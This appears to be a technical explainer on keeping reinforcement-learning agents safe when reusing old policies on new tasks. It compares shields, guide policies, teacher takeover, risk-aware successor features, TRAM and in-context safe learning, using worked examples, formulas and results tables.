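On the original lake without slipping, no cell drops out, and the shield blocks only moves straight into a hole. On slippery ice, cell 6 drops out first because any move from it could end in a hole. Cell 10 follows because its only harmless move might slide to cell 6. Cell 9 drops out next, then cells 8 and 13, then cells 4 and 14. Only the top row and the goal remain, and in the top row the shield allows only the move up. The agent can safely slide along that row forever, but it can never reach the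 goal.

Engineers can loosen the rule by allowing any action whose probability of eventually leading to a fall is below some threshold. The agent may then fall occasionally, and the model must estimate these probabilities accurately.

A shield takes little computation to run because it can look up the allowed actions in a table, but building the table can take a lot. A model with ten variables of ten values each has ten billion states, so engineers leave out everything that doesn't affect safety.

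### Can a shield hide a policy that has forgotten how to be safe?

A shielded agent may cause no accidents even if its policy constantly proposes dangerous actions. If the shield replaces an action before it has any effect, the agent never experiences the harm, so training may not discourage it from proposing the same action again.

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues tested a guardian that works much like a shield. It replaced a simulated robot's action whenever the action differed too much from what an expert policy would do. The robot stayed within its cost limit throughout training, but the policy it learned was not safe without the guardian.

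A guardian that is always on and never fails prevents harm even when the policy proposes unsafe actions. But suppose the guardian misses 2 per cent of unsafe proposals, and the policy makes one such proposal in 1 per cent of episodes. Accidents then happen in 0.02 per cent of episodes. If retraining makes the policy propose an unsafe action in 60 per cent of episodes, accidents rise to 1.2 per cent, sixty times as many, with the same guardian.

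A shield built for the old hazards does not protect the agent from new ones. On the changed lake, the original lake's shield lets an agent following the old policy walk into the new hole at cell 9. It also blocks cell 5, which is now safe, ruling out two of the three shortest routes to the goal.

Engineers can detect a forgetful policy by counting how often the shield intervenes, or by testing the policy in simulation with the shield off. Counting would not reveal the new hole, because the shield never intervenes there. Moeini and colleagues cite a proposed shield that adapts to unfamiliar environments while the agent runs. Such a shield could help with changed dynamics, but could avoid a new hole only if some sign revealed the hole before the agent fell in.

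### Handing over to an old policy in unfamiliar states

A shield also doesn't help the agent choose which safe actions to try, but an old policy can. In the original policy-reuse algorithm, the chance of following the old policy depended only on how many steps had passed. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) makes it depend on how unfamiliar the current state is.

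Their agent keeps a memory of states and the action it would take in each. Let $d$ be the distance from the current state to the nearest one in memory, and $\theta$ the distance beyond which a state counts as unknown. The agent hands control to the old policy with probability

$$\rho(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(k(d/\theta-1)+1\right)}}.$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before the last 1, but the more cautious curve it describes requires a plus.) The number $k$ sets how sharply the probability rises. With $k=6$, the probability is 12 per cent at half the distance $\theta$, 73 per cent at $\theta$ and 98 per cent at one and a half times $\theta$. García and Fernández's earlier method handed over control only beyond $\theta$, which could be too late to save a helicopter that was about to crash.

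The agent's memory starts empty, so at first the old policy makes every decision. When the old policy acts, the agent can add the state and action to its memory. Otherwise, the agent takes the remembered action with a little random noise and keeps the altered action if the result is better than expected.

García and Fernández tested this on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in wind, with ten runs of 5,000 episodes per setting. The helicopter never crashed with $k$ at 1, 3 or 6, but crashes began at 12. With $k=6$, the agent earned about as much reward as the earlier method, which did crash. They found the same pattern in a business simulation, where failure meant bankruptcy.

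These results don't count the harm done while searching for good settings. The noise level came from the earlier study, where it had given the method that crashed its highest reward. García and Fernández recommend starting with a small $k$ and raising it gradually, but an engineer will learn that $k$ is too high when an accident happens.

The quality of the old policy also matters. When the helicopter's old policy crashed occasionally, the agent still learned to fly almost optimally. It crashed less often than the old policy, but it did crash. When the old policy crashed constantly, the agent performed much worse.

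The method assumes that nearby states call for similar actions and that the old policy is safer than random exploration on the target task. In these experiments, the old policies were ready-made controllers for the same task. On the changed lake, the old policy would control every move at first and lead the agent into cell 9.

### A guide that learns caution first

Yang and colleagues train a cautious policy for this role. Their method, SaGui (short for "safe guide"), starts in a controlled setting, such as a simulator, where accidents are acceptable. There the guide, which doesn't know the target task, learns to stay under a cost limit and earns a bonus for moving around.

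A new policy, the student, then learns the target task. It starts each episode in control, and after the first unsafe event the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also learns to imitate the guide, through the reward

$$r(s,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on violations that the algorithm adjusts during training. An action that the guide would rarely choose brings a large penalty while the student is unsafe, and a smaller one as its safety improves.

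In three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each, only SaGui and the expert guardian kept the cost within the limit throughout training. The guardian relied on an expert that had already learned the target task. Two standard safe-learning methods that started from scratch broke the limit early on every task and never became safe on the hardest one. Starting them from a pre-trained policy's parameters did not make them safer. Unlike the guardian's student, SaGui's student was also safe without help.

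Both the student and the guide needed to collect data. When only the student did, it broke the limit early in training. When only the guide did, training was safe, but the student did not learn a good policy. Another version, which reduced the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule, did not stay safe on the two harder tasks.

Like the theorem by Zubia and colleagues, SaGui's safety argument assumes that both tasks have the same actions, that the source limit is at least as strict as the target's, and that the state information the guide receives includes everything that affects future cost. It also requires the guide's expected cost to be the same in both tasks, so a guide that meets the source limit also meets the target limit. That requirement rules out new hazards and any change in dynamics that affects safety. The argument covers only the guide, so the evidence that the student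 and guide are safe together comes from the experiments.

SaGui allows a few unsafe events per episode, because one has to happen before the guide takes over. On the frozen lake, the first unsafe event is a fall, which would end the episode before the guide could take over.

### A warning before the crash

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, the driving study from June 2026, builds on the same idea but uses a cost that rises before an accident. If the agent's car travels at $v$ metres per second and is $g$ metres from another vehicle, the cost is

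$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g}{1.2\,v}\right).$$

At 20 metres per second, the cost is zero for a gap of 24 metres or more and 0.5 for a gap of 12 metres. When the cost passes a threshold, the old policy takes over from the student for the rest of the episode. The threshold falls if the old policy has recently been in control for more than a chosen share of the time, so that it steps in sooner, and rises if it has been in control for less. A share of 5 per cent worked best. The student also has the same kind of imitation reward as in SaGui, so the old policy's influence grows when safety gets worse.

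The table shows how often the finished policies crashed while changing lanes on a simulated highway. The first column gives the average crash rate across three traffic densities. In the second, the other cars followed paths recorded on a real American highway.

| Method | Simulated traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a cost constraint | 5.3% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning the old policy | 3.3% | 10% |
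| Expert guardian | 2.7% | 11% |
| Adaptive teacher | 1.3% | 9% |

In simulated traffic, the adaptive teacher led to 75 per cent fewer crashes and a 7 per cent higher speed than constrained PPO, but constrained PPO did not reuse a prior policy. Compared with fine-tuning, the adaptive teacher reduced crashes by 60 per cent in simulated traffic but lowered the crash rate by only one percentage point in recorded traffic.

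When the researchers replaced the adaptive threshold with a fixed rule for intervention, crashes rose to 7.3 per cent, more than with fine-tuning. They offer no formal safety guarantee. They trained each policy for 500,000 steps on a personal computer with a laptop processor, so a team with little compute could use the method, at least on a problem this small.

### Weighing the risks of several old policies

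An agent with a library of old policies may be able to avoid danger without training a new one. It first needs to quickly estimate how much reward each old policy would collect on the new task. It can do this with successor features if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each old policy, the agent stores $\psi$, the expected total of each feature. When the goal changes, only the weights $w$ change, so the agent can compute the policy's expected return as $\psi^\top w$.

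For example, let the two features on the lake be reaching cell 3 and reaching cell 15. The old policy always reaches cell 15, so its $\psi$ is $(0,1)$ without discounting. If the goal moves to cell 3, the weights become $(1,0)$, so the old policy's value is 0, which the agent can calculate without taking a step.

In 2021, Gimelfarb, Barreto and colleagues, in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, added a penalty for unpredictable returns. Their agent scores each action $a$ under each old policy $i$ by

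$$\psi_i(s,a)^\top w \;-\; \frac{b}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma_i(s,a)\, w,$$

where $\Sigma_i$ records how the feature totals vary together, so the second term is $b/2$ times the variance of the return. The agent takes the action with the highest score in each state, so it can combine parts of several policies. With $b=0.5$, a policy with an average return of 10 and a variance of 16 scores 6, while one with an average of 8 and a variance of 1 scores 7.75.

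The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on four targets and tested it on eight others, some of them surrounded by regions that caused penalties at random. The arm failed less often than one that ignored variance. Raising $b$ reduced failures further, up to about $b = 4$, but also lowered the return.

Variance is a poor measure of many dangers. On the changed lake without slipping, the old policy falls into cell 9 every time, so its return has no variance. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses successor features to predict cost as well as reward. The agent scores actions by expected reward minus $\lambda$ times expected cost, with $\lambda$ estimated from the old policies' values on the new task. In simulations, it visited unsafe states less often than the alternatives. Both methods assume that the dynamics stay the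 same.

### TRAM and the price of skipping retraining

Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2026), in *TRAM*, let the operator define the risk after the old policies are finished, for example by marking a new no-go area on a map. The agent takes the action with the highest score

$$Q_i(s,a) - \kappa\, \rho_i,$$

where $Q_i$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following old policy $i$, $\rho_i$ is that policy's overall risk, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. No policy's parameters change.

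When a barrier was placed in a simulated robot arm's way, the failure rate was 26 per cent with TRAM and 85 per cent with a choice based on reward alone. On a navigation task, TRAM cut the share of episodes in which the robot entered a forbidden circle from 50 to 21 per cent.

The risk $\rho_i$ is a single value for a whole policy, the same in every state, so it can miss dangers that arise when an agent switches between policies. For example, one old policy might pass a barrier on the left and another on the right. Both have a risk of zero, but an agent that switches between them halfway could hit the barrier. Chehade and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that the combined behaviour meets a safety limit.

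They also compared TRAM with constrained PPO trained directly on a new navigation task.

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered the forbidden area |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO, 750,000 training steps | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| TRAM, small penalty | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, medium penalty | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, large penalty | 10.2% | 8.6% |

PPO missed its target of 10 per cent for entering the area but did better than TRAM on both measures at the two smaller penalties. With the large penalty, TRAM was safer but rarely completed the task.

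TRAM's savings also depend on how the team estimates risk. Training PPO took about 40 minutes. TRAM needed 2.6 seconds of computation for an episode of 1,000 steps, but the researchers first had to run each of 39 old policies against the new barrier. At 50 episodes each, those runs would take almost two million steps, which is more than PPO's whole training run. They would also take about half an hour of computation if the policies were run one at a time. When only the map changes, a team that has already recorded where each policy goes can avoid most of this work by checking the recorded positions against the new barrier.

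### Adapting within a cost budget

The in-context agent that Moeini and colleagues introduced in September 2025 learns from its record of rewards and costs on the new task, while its parameters stay fixed. Their method, SCARED, prepares the agent on many tasks by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big),$$

where $G(\tau_k)$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ are the total reward and cost of episode $k$, and $\delta$ is the cost budget. The penalty applies only to episodes with an expected cost above the budget, so a cautious episode cannot make up for a reckless one. The weight $\lambda$ rises as long as the worst episode is over budget. The network also receives the budget as an input, so an operator can change it later.

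In one test, the agent had to find a goal on a 9x9 grid with 25 obstacles and could see only its own position. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre during preparation, but mostly near the edges in the test. Over successive episodes, the agent earned more reward and hit fewer obstacles. A larger budget led to more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. Two methods that, unlike the agent, updated their parameters on the new task failed to learn safe behaviour.

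This agent could learn to avoid the new hole at cell 9 if its preparation had included lakes with holes in many places. But it would probably have to fall in first, because it discovers hidden obstacles by hitting them. The method therefore suits tasks where hazards cause minor damage and the budget allows for some damage. Moeini and colleagues prove that the best solutions of their training problem stay within the budget, but this does not guarantee that a trained network will do so on an unfamiliar task.

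### What each method needs

Few of these experiments varied the data or compute available on the target task, and none compared all the methods. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement based on what each method requires.

| Method | Needed in advance | Cost while running | Fit for a team short of data or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Model of possible moves, hazard labels | Very low | Good for both if the model is small |
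| García and Fernández | Old policy that is safe on the target task | Search through stored states | Little preparation, but thousands of target episodes in the helicopter test |
| SaGui, adaptive teacher | Cost signal, safe old policy | A second policy, plus training of the student | Reduces accidents on the target, but the student still needs full training |
| Risk-aware successor features | Policy library, known features, unchanged dynamics | Low | Good for both once the library exists |
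| TRAM | Policy library, hazard map, risk of each policy | Low | Good if records can supply the risks |
| Safe in-context learning | Preparation on many tasks, cost signal | Grows with the record of experience | Good for data, but poor for compute unless someone else prepares the network |

A team that knows its hazards but has little target data could start with a shield and add a guide, a combination Yang and colleagues propose for future work. Unlike SaGui, the shield would block known dangers from the first step. It cannot suggest useful actions, so the guide would do that. Someone would still have to add new hazards to the shield's model before the agent reached them.
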